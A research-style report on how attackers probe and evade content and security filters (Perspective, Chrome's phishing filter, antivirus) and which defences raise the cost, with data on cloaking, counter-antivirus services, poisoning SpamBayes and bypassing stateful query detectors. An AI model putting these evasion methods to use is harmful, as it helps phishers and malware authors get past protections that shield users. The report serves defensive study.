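Jigsaw revised Perspective repeatedly. An outside audit, *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020), found it much improved after three years of criticism, although the audit focused mainly on false alarms on comments that mention a religion, race or gender. In *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), Lees, Sorensen and colleagues then presented a new model that processes text as bytes instead of words, which fits Gröndahl and colleagues' finding that filters resist disguised words better if they process characters. Lees and colleagues included disguised but readable text in their tests and reported that the new model did better than strong alternatives.

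In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) tested the updated model on difficult examples they had written and found "troubling shortcomings". The test shows that the model still missed some cases, but because the set of examples was fixed, it doesn't measure how quickly an attacker with access to the scores would find them.

Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. Its documentation didn't mention this limit, and tests on short comments would hardly reveal it.

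Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the shutdown to advances in AI, lower demand for a separate tool of this kind, and its own shift to new problems. It does not list evasion as a reason. Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access in February and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

### Code against scores

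Having the code made the attack on Chrome easier and more thorough. The attackers could read off the rules or calculate the best change to a page, all in private. Attacking Perspective meant trying one change after another, and every attempt went through Google's servers, which gave the operator a chance to notice. Hosseini and colleagues suggested temporarily blocking users who repeatedly fail to get a comment through. But on the demonstration page, a failed attempt put no account on a real website at risk, and the attacker got an exact score each time instead of a simple yes or no.

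An operator who keeps the model on a server can also change it without giving attackers the new version. Jigsaw did this often, and the effect could be large. Hartmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. Such an update can make an attacker's dictionary of misspellings outdated, though the attacker can recheck it with a few queries. Silent updates also make test results outdated. Hosseini and colleagues' scores are for Perspective as it was on 24 February 2017, and a website that measured its accuracy one year couldn't assume it was the same the next.

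Keeping a filter's code secret removes some of the attacker's advantages, but Lei and colleagues' experiment suggests it isn't enough if the attacker can see scores. An attacker who didn't know the rules or weights had to change four to five times as many features on the high-scoring pages as one who did, but still got all 305 pages past Chrome's filter.

Google's phishing filter is the one with three published defeats partly also because researchers happened to have access to it. Lei and colleagues looked at eight other phishing detectors, but each was either unavailable to them or gave no scores. The absence of published attacks on a closed product is therefore weak evidence that it is harder to beat. TrafficLight, one of those eight, missed 26 of 32 pages that the researchers had altered to evade only Google's filter.

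## What do real attackers do?

Researchers did nearly all the probing described so far, to learn how thoroughly a filter could be beaten. Criminals want passwords or sales, so they have no reason to go beyond the easiest method that works. Evidence of what criminals do comes from phishing pages, court cases, moderation records and large collections of email, and some of it weakens this report's argument.

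### Pages that hide from the scanner

Phishers don't need to fool a filter if they can hide the page from it. *PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei et al., 2020) measured how well hiding works against the blocklists built into web browsers.

Researchers started with 4,393 addresses of live phishing pages that imitated PayPal. They reported any page that browsers weren't yet blocking, then waited two hours for the blocklists to be updated. After that, 183 pages (4.2%) were still unblocked, and the researchers examined these by hand. No browser ever blocked 96 of them, which stayed online for 17 hours on average.

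At least 146 of the 183 phishing pages used cloaking, where the site shows an error message or a harmless page to any visitor that looks like a crawler. In 177 cases, the link in the email led to a different address, which redirected the victim to the page. Eight of the 96 pages that escaped detection entirely showed their phishing content only after the visitor did something a crawler normally wouldn't. Five required visitors to solve a CAPTCHA, two required them to click a button in a popup window, and one required them to move the mouse.

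None of these tricks lowers a page's score. They work just as well against a classifier that made no errors in testing. Test accuracy doesn't reflect the problem because a test set contains only pages that somebody managed to fetch.

To measure each trick separately, Oest and colleagues then built 2,862 harmless copies of PayPal's login page, with PayPal's permission. They reported most of them to Google and several other organisations at once, then checked at least every ten minutes for a week whether browsers were blocking them. These are the results for Google's blocklist in desktop browsers:

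| Type of page | Blocked within a week | Typical time until blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No evasion | 92.9% | 57 minutes |
| Visible only to phones | 100% | 55 minutes |
| Basic cloaking, reached through a bit.ly link | 86.1% | 2 hours 58 minutes |
| Basic cloaking, reached through a link that turns away known crawlers | 84.3% | 2 hours 43 minutes |
| CAPTCHA, popup or mouse movement required | 0% | – |

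The figure in the first row is low because of one round in September 2019, when PayPal's crawler seems to have failed. In the other five rounds, Google blocked 98% to 100% of the pages that used no evasion. The common tricks therefore reduced the defenders' coverage somewhat and delayed blocking by about two hours. Oest and colleagues cite earlier work finding that a delay like this can increase the number of victims by up to 20%.

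The pages in the second row appeared only on phones. Google's list blocked all of them in desktop browsers, where nobody would have seen them, but none in Chrome or Safari on phones.

The last row covers 324 pages. Microsoft's blocklist did catch 43% of one batch of CAPTCHA pages, but only because it wrongly flagged the CAPTCHA's scrambled code as malware. These results are all from 2019 and early 2020. Chrome's newer checks examine the page the user sees and are designed to counter this kind of hiding, so Chrome may miss fewer of these pages now.

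Most phishers don't have to invent cloaking themselves, because it comes as standard in phishing kits, ready-made packages of all the software needed to run a phishing site. Oest and colleagues took their list of crawlers to turn away from a kit they had often seen in use.

### Cropped logos

Other phishers change the page itself. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked whether attackers do this as researchers do, by calculating how each small change would affect the filter's score. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case of such calculation. They then asked a security company for data from its commercial phishing detector, which used deep learning.

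In July 2022 alone, experts had to check by hand about 9,000 phishing pages that the detector could not classify with confidence. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. These pages are more like Fawcett's playing cards than a reaction to the filter, which is evidence against the idea that an operator's main problem is attackers searching for pages the filter misses.

The researchers studied 100 of the remaining pages to work out why the detector had trouble with them. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reprints their counts. Twenty pages had cropped images, 13 left out the company's logo, 12 used a different logo, and 8 had a background pattern. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that such tricks have been around for decades and still work on modern detectors.

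Changes that get a phishing page past a detector can also make victims suspicious. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed people pages that had got past a real detector. Some fooled most participants, while others were easy to spot.

The case study provides less evidence about probing than its title might suggest, because attackers can probe a filter without computing gradients. Lowd and Meek's First-N procedure doesn't compute them, and neither did the winners of the 2021 phishing contest. A phisher who crops a logo, checks whether browsers block the page, and crops it again is probing by hand. Nobody can tell from the finished page whether that happened, and as the 2024 study notes, only the attacker could confirm it. The 9,000 pages in the sample were also all ones the detector was unsure about, so the sample would exclude any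 page that an attacker had changed to make the detector confident it was legitimate.

Apruzzese and colleagues raise two more practical objections to research on probing. One is that counting queries leaves out the attacker's time. In the 2021 contest, the team that won with 320 queries was the last of the top teams to submit its solutions, and Reeves, who used 608, was the first. Both the team and Reeves relied on knowing how web pages and phishing detectors work. A criminal who is paid by results might well prefer to use more queries and finish sooner.

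Attackers may also get no usable feedback. Facebook's spam detection has four layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The outcome depends on several layers and isn't immediate, so Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a spammer may not be able to tell what caused a message to fail, or that a classifier was involved.

### Cheap changes, modest gains

Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) built 18 phishing detectors for *SpacePhish* and tested 12 kinds of attack on them. They considered the most realistic attacker to be one who can change the phishing site but can't access the detector's internals. Their realistic attacks, which take a phisher almost no effort, made detection 3% to 10% worse, though the most realistic ones had no measurable effect on some detectors.

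This effect is small compared with the 100% success rates that researchers achieved against Chrome's filter. Those researchers had the filter's code or its scores and could tailor their changes to each page until it passed. *SpacePhish* measures the average effect of changes prepared in advance, across many pages. A phisher who never finds out which pages passed gains only that average. But even a small average effect may be enough to get started if the phisher can find out, drop the pages that failed and reuse the others.

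Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan doubt that most phishers would bother to evade a detector. Phishing is supposed to be cheap, most attempts fail anyway, and a page that gets past the filter still has to persuade someone to type in a password. A phisher might earn more by spending the money on a better lure or more messages.

### Testing malware for 0.03 cents

Some criminals pay to probe defenses, and the best evidence comes from malware. Counter-antivirus services charge malware authors to run a file through many antivirus products, and promise to keep the file secret. Legitimate scanning services run the same test, but they share uploaded files with antivirus companies, so using one might get the malware detected before its first use.

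Scan4You was one of the largest. It opened in 2009 and went offline in May 2017, after the arrest of its two main operators. According to Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*, anyone could sign up and pay 15 cents for a single scan or $30 a month for 100,000, which works out to 0.03 cents each. If queries to a spam filter had cost the same as scans at the monthly rate, the 4,262 that First-N needed against the maximum entropy filter would have cost $1.28.

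A federal jury in Virginia convicted Ruslans Bondars, one of Scan4you's two operators, in May 2018, and a judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison that September. The other operator, Jurijs Martisevs, had pleaded guilty in March, according to SecurityWeek. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* describes a customer who used the service to test malware that later stole about 40 million credit and debit card numbers from a retailer's stores. The theft cost the retailer about $292 million.

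The service had at least thousands of users, but it wasn't a big business. Trend Micro estimated that it could have earned up to $15,000 a month in 2013, far less than its operators could have made from click fraud or bank fraud. Even so, $15,000 would pay for 500 monthly packages, which together allow up to 50 million scans.

Trend Micro also has evidence that criminals could do without the service. Although Scan4You promised secrecy, Trend Micro, itself an antivirus company, could see customers' checks of web addresses because they reached its servers. These checks declined from autumn 2013 until about April 2016. After Scan4You closed, Trend Micro saw no considerable growth at VirusCheckMate, Scan4You's biggest remaining competitor, and concluded that most customers had stopped using such services. But Trend Micro was judging by checks of web addresses, so it would have missed customers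 who tested only files or who set up their own collection of antivirus products.

The market survived. On 27 May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized four websites, including AVCheck, which Dutch police called one of the largest counter-antivirus services in international use, according to The Record. TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware* reports that the operation also took down two crypting services, which alter malicious programs so that antivirus products have trouble recognising them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* says that investigators made undercover purchases from the sites and found links to ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment.

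With both services, a criminal can alter a file, scan it, and repeat until none of the products detects it. This is the search from the earlier sections, with files in place of messages and a private copy of the filter in place of the real one. It is an imperfect test of how well classifiers resist attack, because antivirus products also use fixed signatures of known malware, and many watch what a program does once it runs, so a file that passes every scan may still get caught on the victim's computer.

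### Copies of a video and respelled tags

On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. Facebook vice president Guy Rosen reported in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019) that the company removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours. It stopped about 1.2 million of them at upload, so roughly 300,000 were online for at least a short time, not counting any copies Facebook didn't find.

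Once Facebook had the video, its filter only had to recognise new copies of it, which is easier than recognising spam. The filter still missed a fifth of these uploads at first, partly because the copies differed. Facebook counted more than 800 visually distinct versions. That averages at most about 1,900 copies per version, so most uploaders were sharing a version someone else had made.

Rosen described two sources of variation. A core group worked together to keep uploading versions edited to defeat detection. Many other people changed the video without meaning to, for instance by filming a screen with a phone. The core group was adapting to the filter and had good feedback, because uploaders can soon see whether their video has appeared. But Facebook's figures don't separate the two groups, so we can't tell from them how many of the 300,000 copies got through because someone had searched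 for a version that would.

In 2012, Instagram began to block searches for some tags that people used to promote eating disorders. *#thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had switched to misspelled versions of the tags, such as the one in the title. The misspellings became more complex over time. Posts with these tags also drew 15% to 30% more participation and support than posts with the original tags, although this doesn't prove that the ban caused the difference.

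Many of these users were probably ill themselves, and few would have thought of themselves as attackers. They didn't need thousands of queries, because anyone can search for a tag and see whether it returns results. Agreeing on a replacement was harder, because a respelled tag is useless unless other people search for it. Users had to copy each other's spellings, and moderators could find the new spellings in the same way.

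### Has AI made variation cheaper?

Language models can reword a message as often as a spammer likes. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) presents some of the best data on how many spammers use them. The security company and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago studied malicious and unwanted emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They trained programs to recognise AI-written text and tested the programs on emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. People had almost certainly written those emails, so any that a program flagged were false alarms.

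By April 2025, AI had written 51% of the spam but only 14% of the business email compromise emails. The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes, but they were no more urgent than those written by people. The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mostly used AI to improve the quality of their emails and had not changed their strategies.

Some of the spam messages were reworded versions of one another. Barracuda compares this to A/B testing, where a marketer sends several versions of an advertisement to see which does best. If the senders tracked which versions arrived, they were probing, but we can't tell from the emails whether they did. Rewording also helps a spammer who keeps no records, because a filter can't block the whole campaign by recognising one text.

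The data cover only emails that Barracuda had detected, so they don't show whether AI-written spam gets past filters more often. They also end in April 2025, and language models have become much more capable since then, so the share of spam written by AI is probably above 51% by now.

ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) reports higher figures from the security company Kaseya, which claims that 83% of phishing emails and 40% of business email compromise involve AI. The 40% figure is nearly three times Barracuda's. Part of the difference may come from growth since April 2025, and part may come from the definition, because Kaseya's 83% includes emails that use AI "in some way".

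Kaseya also gives a click rate of 54% for AI-generated phishing emails and 12% for ordinary ones. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* gives better evidence of what causes such a gap. In an experiment with 7,700 participants, a program searched the web for each person's email address and had a language model write an email based on what it found. These emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. It made no difference whether a person or a language model had written the generic emails, so the advantage came from the personal details, not better prose.

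Each email cost very little. Graham-Cumming found in 2004 that web pages mentioning a person's address can supply words that the person's filter associates with legitimate mail. A language model can now do that kind of research for every name on a list and use the results to write a sensible message. The experiment measured clicks, so it doesn't show how well such emails get past filters.

Attackers have also made their links harder to recognise. In data from the security company Cofense, 76% of the web addresses that began an infection in 2025 appeared only once across all its customers, according to Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026). But 94% of those addresses used infrastructure that Cofense had seen before. Attackers can vary an address almost for free, whereas new servers take money and effort to set up. Help Net Security credits AI for the variety,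 although Storm's worker bots were already generating a different text for each recipient in 2008.

What the messages ask for has changed much less. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) analyzes phishing emails from 2015 to 2025 in the Nazario dataset. Messages about the recipient's account were the largest group every year, at 42% to 79% of the total, and invoices generally made up another 10% to 25%. The most common request throughout was to click on a link. A filter that learns what phishers want from the victim may therefore stay accurate longer than one that learns how they phrase it.

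### Who does the searching?

Criminals discuss AI mainly where they discuss tools. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) sorts discussions of fraud on Dread, an underground forum, into six stages. Most of the talk about AI was in the Capability stage, where it had become routine. Only 8 of the more than 1,000 events in Execution and Extraction, which come later in a fraud, involved AI. The first AI event appeared 18 months after the release of ChatGPT in one of these stages and 27 months after in the other. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) likewise found very little successful use of the "Dark AI" products sold specifically to criminals.

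Forum posts are incomplete evidence, since people can use a tool without writing about it. But the pattern fits what is known about phishing kits and crypting services, where a few people develop the methods and many others use them.

Bulk spammers mostly rely on volume. The Storm botnet's operators had little reason to study any one filter closely because many small mail domains hardly filtered at all. But sending in bulk can work much like probing. The Cutwail botnet's delivery logs gave its operators much more feedback than any researcher had, whether or not they used it to choose their next messages.

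Some phishers get through by sending little. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) examines messages that passed every layer of email security at five companies and were reported by employees over ten months. Most belonged to small campaigns, about which automated systems had little data. The attackers had usually registered their domains long before sending anything, which helps because filters often treat new domains as suspicious. This takes planning, but not necessarily any test messages. Most other phishers seem to copy evasion techniques, as the spread of cloaking through phishing kits suggests. Buyers of a kit can turn crawlers away without working out which visitors are crawlers, because someone else has already done so.

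Malware developers have the clearest record of systematic probing. They can test in private for a fraction of a cent, and they can use a file that passes against many victims. One Scan4You customer, who was helping to develop the malware toolkit Citadel, connected it directly to Scan4You so that other criminals using the toolkit could scan their malware without visiting the website. Citadel went on to infect more than 11 million computers and led to over $500 million in fraud losses. Its users benefited from probing without having to know how to do it, so the number of attackers who can devise a search themselves is a poor guide to how many filters will face the results.

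## Which defences make probing expensive?

An operator can rarely stop attackers from probing a filter, but can make probing unprofitable. Some defences force the attacker to send more test messages or to risk more on each one. Others shorten the time that a way past the filter keeps working, or reduce what a delivered message is worth. All of these defences have drawbacks, usually false alarms, labelling work or trouble for honest users.

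### Expecting the disguise

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated filtering as a game between an operator and a spammer who disguises messages in response to the filter. In their experiments, each message had these payoffs:

| Outcome | Operator | Spammer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter blocks spam | +1 | 0 |
| Filter passes spam | −1 | +20 |
| Filter passes legitimate mail | +1 | 0 |
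| Filter blocks legitimate mail | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 0 |

The spammer also pays for every change to a message. Suppose that a spam message scores G above the threshold, and that change i lowers the score by gᵢ and costs cᵢ. The cheapest disguise is the solution to

minimise Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ, subject to Σᵢ gᵢdᵢ ≥ G

where dᵢ is 1 if the spammer makes the change and 0 otherwise. If every added word costs the same, the spammer simply adds the strongest good words first. With unequal costs, that can be wasteful. Say the score has to fall by 1.0, and three words would lower it by 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 at costs of 3, 2.2 and 2. The first word gives the most for its price, but it isn't enough, and adding the third brings the cost to 5. The second and third words together do the job for 4.2. If even the cheapest disguise costs more than the 20 that a delivered message is worth, the spammer sends the original.

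The operator can run the same calculation in reverse. For each incoming message x′, the adjusted filter estimates how often spammers would send it, including as a disguise:

P(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every original x that the spammer would send as x′

Suppose a message turns up five times in a sample of legitimate mail and once in a sample of undisguised spam, and the filter expects equal amounts of both. A plain filter passes it. But suppose the message is also the easiest disguise for 40 other spam messages in the sample. The ratio of spam to legitimate mail is then 41 to 5, or 8.2. With a penalty of 10 for a false alarm, the filter should block a message when the ratio is above (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5, so the adjusted filter blocks this one. With a penalty of 100, the limit is 50.5 and the message passes.

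Dalvi and colleagues tested this on a linguistics mailing list with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams. These are the misses with a false-alarm penalty of 10:

| What the spammer could do | Plain filter | Adjusted filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

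The adjusted filter also had fewer false alarms, at most one compared with two for the plain filter. It was designed for spammers who disguise their messages, so it treated a legitimate message that looked like undisguised spam as less suspicious.

The recovery is so complete partly because the filter was built for exactly what the spammer did. The operator knew the spammer's costs, and the spammer knew the filter's weights but didn't know that the operator had adjusted the filter. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, called such perfect knowledge unrealistic, and Dalvi and colleagues themselves thought each side could make only a rough guess.

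They also continued the game for further rounds. In each one, the spammer trained an imitation of the latest filter on that filter's answers and worked out new disguises. The adjusted filter beat a plain one in every round, but its performance alternated between two levels. Once the spammer had overused a set of good words, those words became evidence of spam. The spammer then dropped them, they began to look innocent again, and the cycle repeated.

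*Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) replaces the known costs with guesses. Its method simulates many attackers with randomly drawn gains, costs and beliefs about the filter, and counts how often each disguise would be the best choice. The filter then gives some weight to many possible disguises instead of a lot of weight to one. The operator doesn't need to know the attacker's exact costs, but still has to choose a plausible range for them.

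That range is easy to set too high. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that a spammer can write "cash" instead of "money" or misspell "clearance" without losing much. On mail from Enron, allowing for such swaps meant that disguising spam took considerably less effort than the usual formula implied. They also trained filters on between 5 and 1,000 words. The number of words that gave the lowest error in an ordinary test was generally too small once spammers adapted, because a shorter list leaves them more substitutes that the filter ignores. They got better results by treating each group of interchangeable words as a single feature.

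Jorgensen and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into parts and blocks it if any part looks like spam, so padding one part with good words can't make up for a sales pitch in another. This filter held up better against good-word attacks than ordinary filters did. The simplest version cuts the message in half, and they acknowledged that a spammer could get around it by placing the words differently.

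### Raising the threshold by what people can fake

Many people who adapt to a classifier are not attackers. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success. Parents who find out can buy many books and leave them unread.

In one model, the operator publishes the rule, and each person changes their features if being accepted is worth the effort or expense. Probing is pointless because the rule is already public, so the defence relies entirely on making the right features too hard or expensive to fake.

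When a filter uses only one feature, the solution is to raise the threshold by as much as people can afford to fake. For example, a review site might let accounts post links if they have enough followers. Honest accounts have at least 50 followers and spammers have fewer. A fake follower costs $0.10 and a posted link is worth slightly more than $4, so anyone can afford 40 fakes. The last column shows the average amount that three honest accounts, with 55, 70 and 120 followers, must pay to be accepted.

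| Followers required | Spammers who can buy their way in | Average cost to the honest accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | Those with 10 to 49 followers | $0 |
| 70 | Those with 30 to 49 followers | $0.50 |
| 90 | None | $1.83 |

At a threshold of 90, the site accepts exactly the right accounts, but two of the three honest ones have to buy followers to get in. If they don't, the site rejects them, and they count as false alarms.

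A filter that uses several features should weight each one by how hard it is to fake. Hardt and colleagues tried this on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that gaining followers or leaving out a link is ten times as burdensome for a spammer as writing more words. Their filter beat a standard one even when spammers adapted only a little and the assumed burdens were partly wrong. However, they simulated the adaptation and called their figures for these burdens "rather arbitrary". They also proved that under some assumptions about these burdens, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard.

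*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) examines how this affects honest users. It defines the social burden as the average cost of being accepted for people who deserve to be, as in the last column above. For a broad class of costs, it proves that an institution can't become more accurate by accounting for gaming without increasing this burden.

The burden also falls unevenly. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Under a simple assumption about how hard it is to improve a score, raising the threshold widened the gap between the two groups' burdens. Mail filters probably affect new businesses and small senders similarly, because they have had little time to build a record. Milli and colleagues recommend weighing the burden against accuracy,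 which often means a threshold between the two extremes. If people need time to learn how to game a rule, the operator can also raise the threshold gradually.

### Telling the attacker less

Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a fragile defence, since information about a classifier can leak and outsiders can often infer it from the results. Some institutions are also legally required to explain their decisions. An operator can still limit how much each query reveals by withholding the score. This stops attacks that depend on watching the score fall, but First-N and Best-N need only the classifier's yes-or-no decision.

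Delaying the filter's answer slows some searches much more than others. A halving search needs each answer before choosing the next query, so with a one-hour delay, 20 steps take 20 hours. First-N can test thousands of words at once and get all the answers an hour later. A filter that silently deletes messages gives the sender even less information, but the sender of a legitimate message never learns that it was lost.

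Random answers seem to offer more protection. Suppose the filter gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. A halving search with 20 steps then has only a 12% chance of getting every answer right. But as Lowd and Meek noted, the attacker can repeat each query, here going with the majority answer:

| Copies of each query | Majority is wrong (10% noise) | Majority is wrong (30% noise) |
| --- | --- | --- |
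| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 10% |

If the attacker sends nine copies of each query and the noise is 10%, the chance of getting all 20 steps right rises to 98%. The attacker needs 180 queries instead of 20, while the operator blocks an extra 10% of legitimate mail. Adding noise only near the threshold does less damage, but the attacker can average it out in the same way. The operator could also always give identical messages the same answer, but the attacker would then change an unimportant word in each copy.

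Choosing at random between whole filters is harder to undo. Suppose an operator has two filters with different good words and picks one of them at random for each message. A spammer can average the results of repeated probes to learn how often a message passes, but can't predict which filter will check the next one. A message padded to fool one filter passes about half the time, and to do better the spammer has to pad it for both.

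Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, cite earlier work showing that randomisation forces attackers to make more changes to achieve the same success rate. Their randomised filters for spam and malicious PDF files gave a better balance of detection and false alarms than other hardened filters, even against attacks they weren't designed for. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) suggests that randomness could discourage gaming without making a classifier less accurate. But randomisation may not deter bulk spammers who are satisfied if half their messages get through.

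### Recognising a search in progress

Someone searching for a decision boundary sends many inputs that barely differ, which ordinary users of an image classifier seldom do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that stores each account's recent queries and compares every new one with the 50 most similar. It compares them using a neural network trained to treat a picture and a slightly shifted or rotated copy as similar. If the new query's average difference from those 50 is too small, the operator closes the account.

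They tested two attacks on a classifier of small photographs that returned only a label:

| Attack | Average queries per success | Average detections per success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NES, which estimates the slope of the score | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack, which follows the decision boundary | 14,720 | 288 |

Both attacks succeeded every time, but the detector caught the attacker about once every 51 queries, which is almost as often as possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries to compare with. If a new account costs $1, a single altered picture costs $288 with the cheaper attack. Chen and colleagues also tried versions of NES that rotated, brightened or otherwise changed each query to make the search less obvious, but each version still triggered at least 100 detections on average.

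Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before closing an account, so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered detection. The detector still misses attacks prepared entirely on a substitute model. It also produces false alarms. Chen and colleagues set it to flag 0.1% of ordinary queries, which would be 1,000 a day for a service that receives a million of them, and noted that real services might need a lower rate.

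Closing accounts works only if new ones are expensive. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a detector that compares short fingerprints of queries from all users, so opening more accounts doesn't help. It rejects queries that are too similar instead of banning anyone. It often detected an attack after a handful of queries, when the attack needed thousands to succeed. The operator has to clear the shared record of fingerprints about once a day, but according to the detector's developers, an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete the fastest successful attack.

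In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested attackers who adapted to the detector as well as to the classifier. They attacked four detectors that reject queries too similar to earlier ones, including Blacklight and the one by Chen and colleagues. On several datasets, the best attacks raised their success rate from nearly 0% to nearly 100% with a practical number of queries. The detector is itself a classifier, and attackers can probe its boundary because they learn from each rejection that a query was too similar to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues modified the detectors in several ways, but the attacks still had a high success rate.

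Detectors that look for similar queries face a built-in trade-off, because a wider definition of "similar" catches more attacks but also flags more honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attack queries these detectors can catch at a given false-alarm rate. Newer work, such as *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), also considers attackers who hide their queries among ordinary ones or spread them over several accounts.

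Most of this research is on images. Email would probably be harder, because similar messages are normal there. A shop may send a nearly identical newsletter to a million customers, and a detector must not flag those messages as probing.

### Retraining before the discovery pays

If attackers will find a way through eventually, the operator can try to close it quickly. Suppose that an attacker needs S hours to find a disguise that works, and the operator needs R hours to make it useless. If the attacker then starts a new search, a working disguise exists for this share of the time:

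R / (S + R)

| Time until the operator reacts | Search takes 2 hours | Search takes 4 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | 99% | 98% |
| 1 day | 92% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 33% | 20% |

Defences that slow probing help most when combined with fast retraining. Doubling the length of an attacker's search hardly helps an operator who retrains weekly, but it helps one who reacts within the hour much more. However, the table makes the defender's position look better than it is, because a well-organised attacker would look for the next disguise while still using the current one.

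Retraining quickly is hard because someone has to label examples of the new attack first. Li and Vorobeychik call repeated retraining a weak solution, since evasion is quick and labelling is costly. Lowd and Meek's filters recovered almost completely after retraining, but thousands of labelled examples were already available. The cycle that Dalvi and colleagues observed suggests that a filter retrained only on the latest spam can also lose what it learned from earlier attacks.

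Retraining also lets attackers change the filter itself by corrupting its training data, which is called poisoning. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) tested this on SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains its filter, for instance weekly, on the mail it receives and correctly labels the attacker's messages as spam.

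Those correct labels cause the damage because the attacker's messages contain huge numbers of ordinary words, which the filter learns to treat as signs of spam. When attack messages using a list of 90,000 words from Usenet discussions made up 1% of the training mail, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. Most users would give up on such a filter, and then the attacker's advertisements would reach them.

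This attack is more conspicuous than one would expect from the 1%. When the attacker's mail made up 2% of the messages, it contained more than six times as many words as all the other training mail combined. A more targeted version needs fewer words. Nelson and colleagues imagine a company that wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer, so it sends the customer spam full of words likely to appear in the bid. When the attacker could guess 30% of the words in a message, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. That experiment used 300 attack messages and only 20 targets.

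The researchers tried two defences. One trains a small filter with and without each new message and discards the message if including it causes too many errors. In a preliminary test, this caught every attack message that used a whole dictionary and discarded no ordinary spam. It failed against the attack that targets a bid, because that attack causes no errors until the bid arrives. The other defence adjusts the filter's thresholds after each retraining. It kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but labelled almost all the spam "unsure".

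Fast retraining makes a discovered disguise less useful, but it also lets poisoning take effect sooner. An operator who retrains every hour has less time to check the data the filter is learning from.

### Senders with something to lose

A spammer can add good words to a message for free, but a good reputation takes time to build and is easy to lose. Filters therefore also check the sender's reputation, which makes a search more expensive even if the filter gets no better at classifying text. Suppose that 4,000 of a spammer's test messages get blocked. If an account costs $0.10 and survives 100 blocked messages, the search uses up 40 accounts, which cost $4. If the spammer instead needs a $10 internet domain that survives only ten blocked messages, the search uses up 400 domains, which cost $4,000.

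A sender's reputation is of little use to a filter if anyone can forge that sender's address. Email originally let a sender put any address in the "From" line, and three standards now help receivers check it. SPF lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature. DMARC links these checks to the address the reader sees, and lets the owner tell receivers what to do with messages that fail.

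In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began to require all three from bulk senders, which for Gmail means anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to its users. These senders must also let people unsubscribe with one click and keep the share of their mail that users report as spam below 0.3%. Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, and that senders sent 265 billion fewer of them in 2024.

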